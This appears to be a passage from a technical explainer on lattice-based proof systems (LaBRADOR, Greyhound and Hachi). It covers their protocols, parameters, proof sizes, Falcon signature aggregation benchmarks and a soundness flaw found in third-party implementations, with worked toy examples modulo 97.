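The prover first makes an Ajtai commitment ti = A·si to each vector si, using the same matrix A. With A = (12, 45, 71, 30) modulo 97 from the earlier toy example, the commitments to s1 and s2 are 16 and 19.

At realistic sizes, each of these inner commitments takes about 4 KB, according to the slides for a 2023 talk on joint work by Beullens and Seiler. The first level of a large proof may have 112 vectors, so sending all the inner commitments would take about 450 KB. Instead, the prover splits their coefficients into small digits, makes another Ajtai commitment to the digits, and sends only this outer commitment. The inner commitments become part of the witness for the next level, and later rounds shrink them along with the rest of the witness.

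### A random projection to prove shortness

To check the norm without seeing the witness, the verifier picks a random matrix with 256 rows. Each entry is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. The prover multiplies the matrix by the vector of the witness's coefficients and sends the 256 results.

Each result adds or subtracts about half of the coefficients, so its square is on average half the squared norm of the witness. Over 256 rows, the squared norm of the results averages 128 times that of the witness. Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky showed that it falls below 30 times the witness's squared norm with a probability of about 2^−128.

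The verifier accepts if the norm of the results is at most √128·β. An honest prover meets this condition about half the time and can otherwise ask for a new matrix. A prover who meets it almost certainly has a witness with a norm of at most √(128/30)·β, or about 2.07β. The reduction from R1CS allows for this looser bound.

A cheater might hope that a large result wraps around modulo q and looks small. The earlier version of this lemma (a modular form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma) ruled this out only if the bound stayed below q/(45m) for a witness with m coefficients. The earlier work used a 256-bit modulus, so this limit was harmless there, but with a 32-bit modulus and 2^25 coefficients, the bound would have to be below 3. Beullens and Seiler proved that any bound up to q/125 is safe for a witness of any length, which allows a bound of about 34 million at 32 bits.

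The proof handles long vectors with no dominant coefficient as a separate case. For such a vector, each row gives a result near zero modulo q with probability at most about 0.69, so the probability that all 256 rows do so is below 2^−137.

The prover must also show that the 256 results are correct. Each is the dot product of a public row with the witness, so this adds only 256 equations to the list.

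### Merging the equations and the vectors

The statement may now contain millions of equations. The verifier sends random multipliers, and the prover and verifier each add up the multiplied equations. If one of the original equations is false, the sum still holds with probability 1/q. For a 32-bit modulus q, using four such sums reduces this probability to about 2^−128.

This first step merges the equations that need to hold only in the constant coefficient, including those for the projection, into four sums. For each sum, the prover then sends the other coefficients needed to make it a full polynomial equation. A second step combines these four equations with all the remaining ones into a single equation, using random polynomials as multipliers.

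The next step, which Beullens and Seiler call amortization, merges the vectors. The prover first fixes the dot products gij = ⟨si, sj⟩ of all pairs of vectors. In the toy example, these are g11 = 3, g12 = 1 and g22 = 2. Only then does the verifier choose a random challenge ci for each vector, and the prover answers with

```
z = c1·s1 + … + cr·sr
```

If the challenges are 2 and −1, z is (2, −1, 1, 2). The verifier checks z against the commitments by computing A·z = 24 − 45 + 71 + 60 = 110, which is 13 modulo 97. Combining the commitments with the same challenges also gives 2 × 16 − 19 = 13.

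The verifier also checks the dot products. It computes ⟨z, z⟩ = 10, which should equal c1²·g11 + 2·c1·c2·g12 + c2²·g22 = 12 − 4 + 2 = 10. The original claim was that ⟨s1, s2⟩ = 1, and the verifier can now read this from g12. If the prover had entered 0 for g12, the sum would have been 14.

Both sides of this check are polynomials in the challenges, which the prover learns only after fixing the dot products, so a false dot product almost never passes. The verifier uses a second set of values, hij, to check the terms ⟨φi, si⟩ in the same way.

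Cryptographers call the gij and hij garbage polynomials because most of them are only by-products of multiplying out the sum. Their number grows with r², so they would soon take up more space than the witness they help to shrink. The prover therefore commits to them with outer commitments too and includes them in the next level's witness.

The challenges must be short to keep z short, but numerous enough that nobody can guess them. LaBRADOR uses polynomials with 64 coefficients, of which 23 are 0, 31 are ±1 and 10 are ±2. There are more than 2^128 of these, and the protocol keeps only the ones that make a vector at most 15 times longer when multiplied by it, about one in six. The difference between any two distinct challenges also has an inverse, which the extractor needs.

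### Recursion

The new witness consists of z, the inner commitments and the garbage polynomials. The verifier has to check only dot-product equations and norm bounds on them, so the result is another instance of the principal relation.

The coefficients of z are larger than those of the original vectors, so before repeating the protocol, the prover splits z into a low and a high part, z = z0 + B·z1, for a suitable base B. The prover then cuts the long vectors into several shorter ones, so that there are again many vectors to merge.

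Using more vectors makes z shorter but produces more garbage. The best number is roughly the cube root of the witness size, which reduces a witness of size N to about N^(2/3) at each level. In practice, six or seven levels give the shortest proofs. Beullens and Seiler list the levels for a statement with 2^25 equations on bits:

| Level | Vectors | Polynomials per vector | Witness (KB) | Added to the proof (KB) |
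|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction from R1CS | – | – | 4,096 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 112 | 37,450 | 32,768 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 33 | 4,780 | 5,107 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,231 | 713 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 8 | 616 | 196 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 7 | 326 | 85 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 5 | 326 | 56 | 4.22 |
| 7 | 4 | 163 | 41 | 30.91 |

The witness grows eightfold at the start because the reduction adds the vectors a, b and c to the original witness vector, and then adds a copy of all four with 1/X in place of X. After that, the witness shrinks quickly.

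At the last level, the prover sends the remaining vectors openly, without outer commitments. The verifier also reveals the challenges one at a time, so the prover can combine garbage terms that would otherwise have to stay separate. This level contributes more than half of the 53.84 KB total, and its size hardly depends on the original statement. Reducing the number of equations on bits by a factor of 32, to 2^20, therefore shortens the proof by less than 5 KB, to 49.02 KB.

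### What the extractor recovers

The extractor still has to divide. It takes two accepted answers, z and z', whose challenges differ only in ci, and computes si = (z − z')/(ci − ci'). As in the lattice versions of Bulletproofs, this quotient might be long. It is guaranteed only to become short when multiplied by ci − ci'.

This weaker property makes the commitment binding if Module-SIS is hard at a suitably larger bound, so the prover cannot switch to a different si from one run to the next. The equations for the random projection therefore apply to this particular vector and imply that the vector itself is short.

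At each level, the extractor therefore recovers a witness within a factor of 2.07 of that level's bound, however many levels lie below. The parameters have to allow for the slack at one level and the next, but the factors don't multiply across all seven levels. The probability of cheating is at most 2^−125 at each level, and these probabilities add, so the total for seven levels is at most about 2^−122.

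Beullens and Seiler proved this for the interactive protocol. The published proof sizes assume the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which lets a cheater retry in private at any of several rounds within each level. Aardal, Aranha and colleagues gave the first complete analysis of knowledge soundness for the non-interactive version in *Aggregating Falcon Signatures with LaBRADOR* (2024). They had to develop a new framework, predicate special soundness, to analyse the many kinds of rounds separately and combine the results.

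### Parameters and proof sizes

The ring degree of 64 and the modulus near 2^32 are the same at every level, but Beullens and Seiler choose the smallest module rank at each level that gives an estimated 128 bits of security for the norms there. An inner commitment of about 4 KB corresponds to a module rank of about 16, since each polynomial takes 256 bytes. The outer commitments are much smaller because the prover opens them without the extra slack from merging.

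For arithmetic modulo 2^64 + 1, Beullens and Seiler compare LaBRADOR with four hash-based systems. Proof sizes are in kilobytes:

| System | 2^10 equations | 2^15 equations | 2^20 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBRADOR | 47 | 52 | 58 |
| Shockwave | 72 | 284 | 1,384 |
| Aurora | 235 | 461 | 831 |
| Ligero | 135 | 721 | 4,905 |
| Brakedown | 1,279 | 3,165 | 10,230 |

At 2^20 equations, LaBRADOR's proof is 14 times shorter than Aurora's, 24 times shorter than Shockwave's and 85 times shorter than Ligero's. At 2^10 equations, its advantage over Shockwave is only about a third.

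The comparison is not uniform because Beullens and Seiler ran Aurora and Ligero themselves with a 64-bit field, but took the figures for Shockwave and Brakedown from an earlier paper that used a 256-bit field. They also ran Aurora at a provable security level. Its proofs become much smaller if users accept certain heuristics, although Beullens and Seiler say that LaBRADOR's are still smaller. Hash-based systems have improved since 2023, so the table doesn't show how the two approaches compare today.

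The largest statement in the table is close to the limit for the chosen modulus. Larger statements have longer witnesses, and the modulus q must be large enough to keep their dot products from wrapping around. With as many variables as equations, Beullens and Seiler's condition for arithmetic statements allows about 1.7 million equations with a 32-bit modulus. Larger statements would need a larger modulus, which would lengthen the proof somewhat.

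### Why verification is slow

The verifier has to derive the statement for each level from the one before, without ever seeing the original witness. The merged equation has a public coefficient for every polynomial in the witness. To compute these coefficients, the verifier must process all the original equations and all the random rows of the projection matrix.

For the example with 2^25 equations, the first level's witness has about 268 million coefficients, so the projection matrix has about 69 billion entries. A short seed is enough to generate the matrix, but the verifier still has to process all of it. The later levels take much less computation because their witnesses are smaller.

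A verifier might process the equations faster if the statement has a repetitive structure, but the random matrix has no such structure. Greyhound, a polynomial commitment from 2024, uses LaBRADOR only for its last step. zkSecurity's *Playing with LaBRADOR* explains that the checks remaining at that step are dot-product equations.

LaBRADOR also lacks zero knowledge, since the final level reveals combinations of the secret data. A developer who wants to keep its weights secret therefore cannot use the basic protocol. Beullens and Seiler suggest first running a small zero-knowledge protocol to mask the witness, then using LaBRADOR to shrink the result. Three years later, *A Toolkit for Succinct Lattice-Based Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Biasioli, Bolboceanu and colleagues, 2026) provided the first concrete construction and implementation of this idea. They combined LaBRADOR with an existing zero-knowledge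 system whose proofs grow in proportion to the witness, and described the integration as far from trivial.

### Implementations and signature aggregation

Most published timings are for proofs about digital signatures. Many blockchains store large numbers of these signatures, and post-quantum ones are long. Falcon is a lattice signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST chose to standardize. A Falcon signature takes 666 bytes, whereas the elliptic-curve signatures that Ethereum users make today take less than 100. An aggregator could replace thousands of Falcon signatures with one short proof that they are all valid.

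Falcon suits LaBRADOR well because the witness, a signature, is already short and satisfies a linear equation. A public key is a polynomial h, and a signature is a pair of short polynomials s1 and s2 that satisfy s1 + h·s2 = t, where t is a hash of the message and a random salt. Falcon works modulo 12,289, so the prover adds a polynomial v and proves s1 + h·s2 + 12,289·v = t modulo LaBRADOR's larger modulus q. Proving that s1, s2 and v are short ensures that this equation holds over the integers, without wrapping around modulo q.

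Each signature needs its own norm bound, because under a bound on the total norm a forger could offset one signature that is too long with many short ones. Aardal and colleagues prove that, for each signature, the permitted squared norm minus the actual squared norm is a sum of four squares. Such a sum cannot be negative, so the signature is within its bound, and Lagrange's four-square theorem guarantees that every non-negative integer can be written this way.

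*The LaZer Library*, by Lyubashevsky, Seiler and Steuer, describes a software library whose LaBRADOR code instead writes the difference in binary. The library also rearranges large collections of small vectors into a few long ones, because the original protocol would compute a garbage polynomial for every pair of vectors, which would be far too many for thousands of signatures.

On a single processor thread, LaZer aggregated 1,024 Falcon signatures in 0.6 seconds, using 200 MB of memory, and produced a 73.5 KB proof. For 100,000 signatures, it took 65 seconds and 25.5 GB, and the proof was 72.3 KB. An earlier hash-based aggregator took 25.7 seconds and 9.5 GB for 1,024 signatures and produced a 165 KB proof. The comparison is rough because the earlier aggregator ran on eight cores and used simpler signatures, whose keys can each safely sign only one message, but LaZer's prover was clearly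 faster. LaZer's verifier was only about 40 percent faster than its prover.

In *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, Nevado, Kim and Stopar independently ran LaZer's code after modifying it to handle larger batches. On one thread, 3,000 signatures took 1.7 seconds to prove and 0.77 seconds to verify, while 10,000 took 5.96 and 2.65 seconds. The proof was 77.8 KB for 3,000 signatures and 74.1 KB for 10,000. Verification time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of signatures, while proof size stayed about the same.

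For comparison, Nevado and colleagues cite a hash-based system that aggregated 8,192 signatures in 5 seconds and verified them in 106 milliseconds, using four threads. Its proof was 1.7 MB, which its developers hoped to reduce to about 128 KB. Even allowing for the extra threads, its verification was several times faster than LaBRADOR's.

In a test by Nevado and colleagues, deriving the new statement took about 90 percent of the verifier's time, and most of that went into merging equations. Within the merging, combining the rows of the projection matrix took the most time. They also tried using several threads, but this did not speed up the verifier. Each round of merging depends on a hash of the previous one, so the rounds cannot run at the same time, and splitting up the matrix operations made them slower. Nevado and colleagues suspect that the code already used all the available memory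 bandwidth.

Small batches gain little from aggregation because the proof has a fixed overhead of tens of kilobytes, and the public keys and salts take additional space. Sanso, Thiery and Wagner, in *Revisiting Falcon signature aggregation for PQ mempools*, compared the total space that Ethereum transactions would need with aggregation and with an unaggregated variant of Falcon that doesn't require storing public keys. Aggregation takes less space only above about 200 transactions, and a typical Ethereum block contains about 250.

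These timings come from signature benchmarks, which are a favourable case. In a training run, the prover must split values into digits to make them short, and the equations include multiplications between secret values, so the time per value is probably longer than in these benchmarks.

*Orthus* (Bolboceanu, Bootle and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, reduces the verifier's work for lattice statements such as signatures. Its verification time grows with the square root of the witness size. For 2^17 Falcon signatures, the implementation verifies nine times faster.

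## Greyhound: polynomial commitments with sublinear verification

LaBRADOR's verifier has to process the whole statement, but some statements are more regular than a general R1CS. One is the claim that a committed polynomial takes the value y at a point x. This claim involves N secret coefficients, each multiplied by a public power of x. *Greyhound* (Nguyen and Seiler, 2024) uses this regularity to reduce the claim to a statement about roughly √N values, and runs LaBRADOR only on that smaller statement. The commitment has a transparent setup and rests on Module-SIS. The prover's work grows in proportion to N and the verifier's in proportion to √N. An evaluation proof for a polynomial with 2^30 coefficients is 53 KB.

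### Arranging the coefficients in a square

Take a polynomial with 16 coefficients and write them into a four-by-four matrix F, one column after another:

```
      1  0  1  0
F  =  0  1  1  0
      1  1  0  1
      1  0  0  0
```

The first column holds the coefficients of 1, X, X² and X³, the second those of X⁴ to X⁷, and so on. The polynomial is therefore 1 + X² + X³ + X⁵ + X⁶ + X⁸ + X⁹ + X¹⁴. The powers of x rise by one from row to row and by four from column to column, so two short vectors are enough to describe all sixteen:

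```
f(x) = aᵀ F b,   a = (1, x, x², x³),   b = (1, x⁴, x⁸, x¹²)
```

At x = 2, working modulo 97, a is (1, 2, 4, 8) and b is (1, 16, 62, 22). Multiplying a by F gives w = (13, 6, 3, 4), where each entry is the value at x = 2 of one column of F read as a polynomial. Multiplying w by b gives 13 + 96 + 186 + 88 = 383, or 92 modulo 97. Direct evaluation gives f(2) = 17,261, which is also 92 modulo 97.

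If the prover supplies w, the verifier can finish the evaluation with four multiplications instead of sixteen. For a million coefficients, it needs about a thousand. zkSecurity lists Ligero and Brakedown, both hash-based, among the earlier systems that used this technique. Greyhound differs in how it proves that w is correct and how it avoids sending vectors of length √N.

### The three-round protocol

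To commit to the polynomial, the prover makes an Ajtai commitment to each column. With the matrix A = (12, 45, 71, 30) from the earlier toy examples, the four commitments are t = (16, 19, 57, 71). As in LaBRADOR, these are inner commitments, and the prover publishes only an outer commitment u to their digits. The protocol is easier to follow if we first suppose that the verifier can see t and w directly.

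The prover starts by fixing w. The verifier then chooses one random challenge for each column, say c = (1, −1, 2, 1), and the prover answers with the corresponding combination of the columns, z = (3, 1, 1, 1). The verifier makes three checks:

```
b·w = y      13 + 96 + 186 + 88 ≡ 92
c·w = a·z    13 − 6 + 6 + 4 = 17  and  3 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 17
c·t = A·z    16 − 19 + 114 + 71 = 182  and  36 + 45 + 71 + 30 = 182
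```

The third check ties z to the committed columns, the second ties w to z, and the first ties the claimed value to w. The verifier must also check that z is short.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that f(2) is 93. Raising the first entry of w from 13 to 14 satisfies the first check but fails the second, because c·w becomes 18 while a·z is still 17. Some other false w would satisfy both checks for this c, but the prover must fix w before the verifier picks c, so it cannot work out which w to use.

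In the full protocol, w is too long to send, so the prover first sends v, a short commitment to the digits of w. The verifier replies with a challenge, and the prover then reveals z and the digits of w and t. The verifier needs two more checks to confirm that the revealed digits match v and u.

The extractor recovers the polynomial one column at a time. It reruns the prover with only the first challenge changed, from 1 to 2, and gets z' = (4, 1, 2, 2). Subtracting z leaves (1, 0, 1, 1), which is the first column. Recovering r columns takes r + 1 answers. When two challenges differ by something other than 1, the extractor has to divide by the difference, which gives the same weaker guarantee of shortness as in LaBRADOR.

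A cheater's chance of passing this stage is at most about r, the number of columns, divided by the number of possible challenges. Each challenge is a polynomial with 32 coefficients of ±1, eight of ±2 and the rest zero, which gives about 2^124 possible challenges. With 1,329 columns, the bound is about 2^−114, and the LaBRADOR stage adds its own error. The theorem covers only classical provers, unlike the proof by Cini and colleagues.

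### Handing the checks to LaBRADOR

Stopping after these three rounds would give a working commitment with a proof of about √N values. Greyhound goes further because all the verifier's checks are linear once c is known. In the toy example, the prover claims to know twelve numbers (the entries of w, t and z) that satisfy

```
w1 + 16·w2 + 62·w3 + 22·w4                                  = 92
w1 − w2 + 2·w3 + w4  −  (z1 + 2·z2 + 4·z3 + 8·z4)           = 0
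t1 − t2 + 2·t3 + t4  −  (12·z1 + 45·z2 + 71·z3 + 30·z4)     = 0
```

Every coefficient is public, so each line is a dot product between a public vector and the secret one. Twelve unknowns are hardly an improvement on sixteen, but the gap widens quickly with N. In the full protocol, the prover replaces w and t with their digits. Writing ŵ and t̂ for the digits, and G for the public matrix that puts digits back together, the complete system is:

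```
D·ŵ                = v     (ŵ matches the first message)
B·t̂                = u     (t̂ matches the commitment)
b·(G·ŵ)            = y     (the evaluation)
c·(G·ŵ) − a·z      = 0     (w agrees with z)
c·(G·t̂) − A·z      = 0     (z agrees with the commitments)
```

D and B are random public matrices like A. Together with a bound on the norm of (ŵ, t̂, z), these equations are a special case of LaBRADOR's principal relation, with no products of secret vectors. With Nguyen and Seiler's parameters, there are 34 equations between polynomials. The prover splits the long secret vector into pieces of equal length, and the verifier splits each row of coefficients at the same positions. They then run LaBRADOR on the result, so the prover never sends ŵ, t̂ or z.

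The new statement has length √N, so LaBRADOR's verifier takes time on the order of √N. Each level of LaBRADOR reduces a witness of size M to about M^(2/3), so the number of levels, and therefore the proof length, grows only with log log N. Squaring the size of the polynomial adds one or two levels.

The prover benefits too, because LaBRADOR adds little to its running time for large polynomials. The three-round protocol processes every coefficient and takes time proportional to N. Computing the garbage polynomials, the slowest part of LaBRADOR, takes at most about N^(2/3) operations on what remains.

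### Splitting coefficients into digits

The toy matrix contained only zeros and ones, but in practice a polynomial's coefficients can be any numbers modulo q, so the prover has to split them into digits before committing. Digits may be negative, which keeps them closer to zero. In base 4, with digits from −2 to 1, the number 14 becomes (−2, 0, 1), because −2 + 0·4 + 1·16 = 14. Recombining the digits is a weighted sum, so the weights 1, 4 and 16 go into the public vector a, and the verifier doesn't need a separate step to undo the split.

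Splitting coefficients into digits makes the committed data longer. At N = 2^30, Nguyen and Seiler use base 16, which gives eight digits for each 32-bit coefficient, so the prover commits to about 8.6 billion digits instead of one billion coefficients. Each column grows from 12,625 polynomials to 101,000, and multiplying 1,329 such columns by a matrix with 18 rows takes about 2.4 billion polynomial multiplications.

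A larger base would mean fewer digits but a longer z. At this size, no digit is larger than 8, but z sums 1,329 columns multiplied by challenges, so a typical coefficient of z is around 1,350 by Nguyen and Seiler's variance formula. The prover splits z into two parts before passing it on. As the polynomial grows, z sums more columns, so the digits have to shrink. The base falls from 64 at N = 2^26 to 32 at 2^28 and 16 at 2^30.

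Splitting into digits is also why the real matrix isn't square. Each additional column adds 19 polynomials to the statement that LaBRADOR receives, 18 for its inner commitment and one for its entry in w, and each of these is split into digits. An additional row only makes z longer, which adds two polynomials per digit. The total is smallest when the matrix is about 9.5 times taller than it is wide.

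### Packing 64 coefficients into one polynomial

To use Module-SIS, Greyhound packs 64 consecutive coefficients of f into each matrix entry. The evaluation must then produce an ordinary number from an equation between polynomials, which LaBRADOR's replacement of X with 1/X also makes possible. For example, in a ring of degree 2, where 1/X = −X, the prover packs f0 and f1 as f0 + f1·X. Multiplying this by 1 − x·X gives a polynomial whose constant coefficient is f0 + x·f1, the value at x.

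Each entry holds 64 coefficients. The same multiplication evaluates each entry at x, so the vectors a and b need only powers of x^64. The prover sends all 64 coefficients of the resulting polynomial. The verifier reads the claimed value f(x) from the constant coefficient and ignores the other 63, which are by-products.

### Parameters and proof sizes

Greyhound uses the same ring degree of 64 and modulus near 2^32 as LaBRADOR. Nguyen and Seiler implemented three sizes. The number of polynomials passed to LaBRADOR follows from their formula for the length of the secret vector. The last column shows how much Greyhound's own messages add to the proof.

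| N | Columns | Polynomials per column | Digits per coefficient | Polynomials passed to LaBRADOR | Greyhound's share of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^26 | 333 | 3,156 | 5 | 63,000 | 3.75 KB |
| 2^28 | 665 | 6,312 | 6 | 139,000 | 3.75 KB |
| 2^30 | 1,329 | 12,625 | 8 | 328,000 | 4.25 KB |

The largest polynomial starts as 16.8 million packed entries, so the three-round protocol shrinks the problem by a factor of about 51 before LaBRADOR begins. When N increases by a factor of 16, the number of polynomials passed to LaBRADOR increases by a factor of only about five, or four without the extra digits. A polynomial with 2^30 coefficients of 32 bits takes up 4 GiB, roughly the size of a billion-parameter model's weights at full precision.

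The 3.75 KB at the two smaller sizes corresponds to fifteen polynomials of 256 bytes each: seven for the commitment u, seven for v and one for the evaluation. Of the 53 KB total at 2^30, about 49 KB comes from LaBRADOR, mostly from its last levels. Nguyen and Seiler expect the proofs could be shorter, because their code uses only powers of two as bases and picks each LaBRADOR level's parameters separately instead of optimising all levels together. They believe better choices at the last levels would not slow the system down, since those levels take little time.

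The verifier is still slow. Checking the five equations directly takes about 2.7 million polynomial multiplications at 2^30, roughly a thousandth of what recomputing the commitment would take. LaBRADOR's random projection adds more work, because the secret vector has about 21 million coefficients and the projection matrix therefore has about 5.4 billion random entries at the first level alone.

Two later designs aim to reduce this verification cost. *Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) verifies 12.5 times faster than Greyhound, with proofs of about 55 KB. *HyperWolf* (Zhang, Gao and Xiao, 2025) arranges the coefficients in an array with more than two dimensions instead of a matrix, which reduces the verifier's time to the order of log N. However, HyperWolf's proofs also grow with log N, while Greyhound's grow only with log log N (Ban and Lee, *A Brief Survey of Two Recent Polynomial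 Commitment Schemes from Lattices*).

### Comparisons with SLAP, Ligero and Brakedown

Nguyen and Seiler report that at N = 2^30 their proofs are more than 10,000 times smaller than SLAP's. Cini and colleagues list a SLAP proof size that gives a similar ratio, about 14,500. SLAP is a weak baseline, though, because Albrecht and colleagues explicitly left concrete efficiency to future work.

The hash-based schemes in the comparison are Ligero, from 2017, and Brakedown, from 2021 but published at CRYPTO 2023. Nguyen and Seiler say their own proofs are around three orders of magnitude smaller than both. Nguyen's 2024 talk gives proof sizes for 2^20 coefficients, which allow a rough check. Ligero and Brakedown proofs grow with √N, so they should be 32 times larger at 2^30. That would make Greyhound's proofs about 600 times smaller than Ligero's and nearly 6,000 times smaller than Brakedown's.

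Much of this advantage comes from comparing Greyhound with Ligero and Brakedown. Both use the same matrix trick, but their provers send vectors of length √N, while Greyhound's prover runs a second proof system to shrink them. The gap in proof size therefore widens as N grows, regardless of the merits of lattices. At N = 2^20, Ligero's proof would be only about 20 times the size of a 50 KB proof. Hash-based schemes with recursion, such as FRI, are closer competitors. In the talk's figures for N = 2^20, FRI's proofs are less than half the size of Ligero's.

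The running times need similar care. Nguyen and Seiler timed Greyhound on one core of an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor at 3.2 GHz, but copied the figures for the other systems from older papers, some of them for polynomials half the size. They also used different settings of Ligero for the size and speed comparisons. The large speed-up they found was in committing to the polynomial, not in proving an evaluation. That speed-up still matters for a training run, where the prover has to commit to an enormous table of values but may need to evaluate it at only a few points.

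### What a surrounding proof system must add

Greyhound is only a polynomial commitment scheme, so it cannot show by itself that a program ran correctly. A surrounding protocol has to turn the program into polynomials and use Greyhound to prove their evaluations. zkSecurity describes Greyhound as essentially plug-and-play with existing proof systems of this type. Its design does fit them, but three details prevent a direct substitution.

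The first is the size of the field. With Greyhound's 32-bit modulus, a random check at one point could miss a false claim about a million equations with probability up to one in 2,048. To bring that probability below 2^−128, the surrounding system would have to repeat the check at about twelve points or work in a larger field. Greyhound can merge proofs for many polynomials at the same point into one z, but with different points the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of points. Hachi shows how to evaluate polynomials over larger fields built from the same 32-bit numbers.

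Greyhound handles polynomials in one variable, but systems built on the sum-check protocol need polynomials in many variables. The matrix trick works for these because their evaluations also split into two short vectors. Hachi and HyperWolf both support polynomials in many variables.

The basic scheme does not hide the polynomial, and even the by-product coefficients in the evaluation message leak information about it. To prevent this, Nguyen and Seiler add randomness to the outer commitments and mask the evaluation message y. The prover commits to four random polynomials l whose constant coefficient is zero. The verifier then picks random numbers α, and for each of them the prover sends l + α·y instead of y. The constant coefficient of this sum is α times the claimed value, which the verifier can check, and the random l hides the other coefficients. This adds only 0.75 KB, but the LaBRADOR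 stage must also be zero-knowledge.

A developer proving a long training run in parts might want to merge Greyhound commitments by adding them. Ban and Lee list this additive property among the scheme's features. *Discussion on Greyhound PCS*, a forum post, calls the scheme plausibly homomorphic but expresses uncertainty about the norm checks. The sum of two outer commitments is a commitment to the summed digits, which still recombine to the sum of the polynomials. But the digits grow with each addition, so merging thousands of commitments would require either larger parameters or a proof that the prover has split the result into small digits again.

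### Software, and a flaw in the ports

Nguyen and Seiler published their C implementation of Greyhound and LaBRADOR. It runs on a single thread and relies on AVX-512, a set of processor instructions that operate on many numbers at once. They suggest that newer instructions for 52-bit integers could reduce the computation needed for commitments by a factor of 16.

The way this code multiplies polynomials turned out to matter for anyone copying it. The fastest method is the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform, which replaces one large multiplication with 64 small ones. It works directly only if X^64 + 1 splits into 64 factors modulo q. Nguyen and Seiler chose a q for which it splits into two, because the security proof requires it. So their code computes each product modulo several smaller primes that do allow the transform, then combines the results.

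A small example shows why the number of factors matters. Modulo 97, X² + 1 splits into (X − 22)(X + 22). Suppose a prover's false equation is off by X − 22, and the verifier multiplies this error by a random polynomial and checks whether the product is zero modulo X² + 1. The product is zero whenever the random polynomial is a multiple of X + 22, which happens with probability 1/97. If X² + 1 did not split, the error would be hidden only if the random polynomial were zero, which has probability 1/97². At full size, the chance of hiding an error is about 2^−1024 with two factors, and 2^−31 with 64 factors and a 31-bit prime.

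By 2025, Greyhound had two further implementations. zkSecurity reported that the Rust library LattiRust had just released one and that Ingonyama had announced support in its ICICLE library, but gave no timings for either. In April 2026, zkSecurity examined the soundness of the LaBRADOR code in both projects and found that ICICLE's version used a modulus chosen for fast transforms. The modulus is the product of two 31-bit primes, and X^64 + 1 splits completely modulo each of them. This leaves about 31 bits of soundness instead of 128, so under Fiat–Shamir a cheater would expect to pass the faulty check after about two billion private attempts.

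LattiRust's core code doesn't fix a modulus, so the flaw affects only an example in the repository. That example has about 18 bits of soundness. It uses 2^64 + 1 as the modulus of the proof system, whereas LaBRADOR's arithmetic reduction uses that number for the statement. Multiplication for the kind of modulus that Greyhound needs is planned work on LattiRust's roadmap. Nguyen and Seiler's C code passed with the full 128 bits of soundness.

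Passing the faulty check is not enough by itself to forge a proof, because an error confined to one factor usually corresponds to a polynomial with large coefficients, which the separate test for shortness would catch. zkSecurity describes a way around that test for purely linear statements whose public coefficients already contain the multiple the cheater needs. Greyhound's statements are linear, but most of their coefficients come from random matrices that the prover cannot choose, so it is unclear whether the trick would work. An auditor still has no reason to accept the risk, since a proof from the flawed code looks exactly like one from sound code.

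## Hachi: reducing the verifier's work

Greyhound's verifier handles only about √N values, but each is a polynomial with 64 coefficients, and multiplying two of these takes far more work than multiplying two numbers. *Hachi*, which Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang published in January 2026, removes all of these multiplications from the verifier's work. Like Greyhound, it relies on the Module-SIS assumption.

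### Two kinds of arithmetic

Fast proof systems work with multilinear polynomials over a field. A field is a number system in which every nonzero element has an inverse, such as the integers modulo a prime. In a multilinear polynomial, no variable has a power above one. The values at inputs made of zeros and ones determine the whole polynomial, so a table of 2^ℓ numbers becomes a polynomial in ℓ variables. For example, the toy vector s = (1, 0, 1, 1) becomes

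```
s(x1, x2) = 1 − x2 + x1·x2
```

which takes the values 1, 0, 1 and 1 at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

Lattice commitments use arithmetic in a ring of polynomials modulo X^d + 1. For d = 64, multiplying two ring elements term by term takes 4,096 coefficient multiplications, and Greyhound's modulus prevents direct use of the faster NTT method.

*Sublinear Proofs over Polynomial Rings* (Huang, Mao and Zhang, 2025) describes this gap between rings and fields as a major obstacle to efficient proofs about lattice cryptography. Hachi moves the lattice equations into a field and checks them there with the sum-check protocol. If a field-based protocol were run inside the ring instead, the verifier would have to do ring multiplications at every step.

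### Sum-check on a toy commitment

Suppose the prover wants to show that the toy commitment to s is 16, without revealing s. The public matrix is A = (12, 45, 71, 30), so the claim is that A·s = 16 modulo 97. The matrix also becomes a multilinear polynomial:

```
A(x1, x2) = 12 + 59·x1 + 33·x2 − 74·x1·x2
```

The claim is now that the product A(x1, x2)·s(x1, x2), added up over the four inputs made of zeros and ones, gives 16.

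In the first round, the prover adds up the cases x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 but keeps x1 as a variable. This gives the polynomial g1(X) = 12 + 7X − 15X². The verifier checks that g1(0) + g1(1) = 12 + 4 = 16, then replaces x1 with a random number, say 2. The claimed total becomes g1(2) = −34, or 63 modulo 97.

In the second round, the prover sends g2(Y) = 33 + 15Y − 18Y², the product with x1 fixed at 2. The verifier checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = 33 + 30 = 63, then replaces x2 with another random number, say 5. The claim is now that A(2, 5)·s(2, 5) equals g2(5), which is 46 modulo 97.

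The verifier computes A(2, 5) = 40 from the public matrix. The prover supplies s(2, 5) = 6 and an evaluation proof that this is the committed polynomial's value. Since 40 × 6 = 240 ≡ 46, the verifier accepts. This reduces a claim about the whole secret vector to one about a single value of its polynomial.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 17. The true g1 adds up to 16, so the prover would have to send a different polynomial, such as 12 + 8X − 15X². Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the randomly chosen point exposes the false claim unless it is one of those. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the general bound. If each round's polynomial has degree at most D, a cheating prover escapes detection in that round with probability at most D/q, and these bounds add up over the rounds.

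### Why a small modulus needs an extension field

That bound is a problem for lattice systems, whose arithmetic is faster with a small q. With a 32-bit modulus, a table of 2^25 entries and polynomials of degree 2, the bound is 50/2^32, or about one in 86 million.

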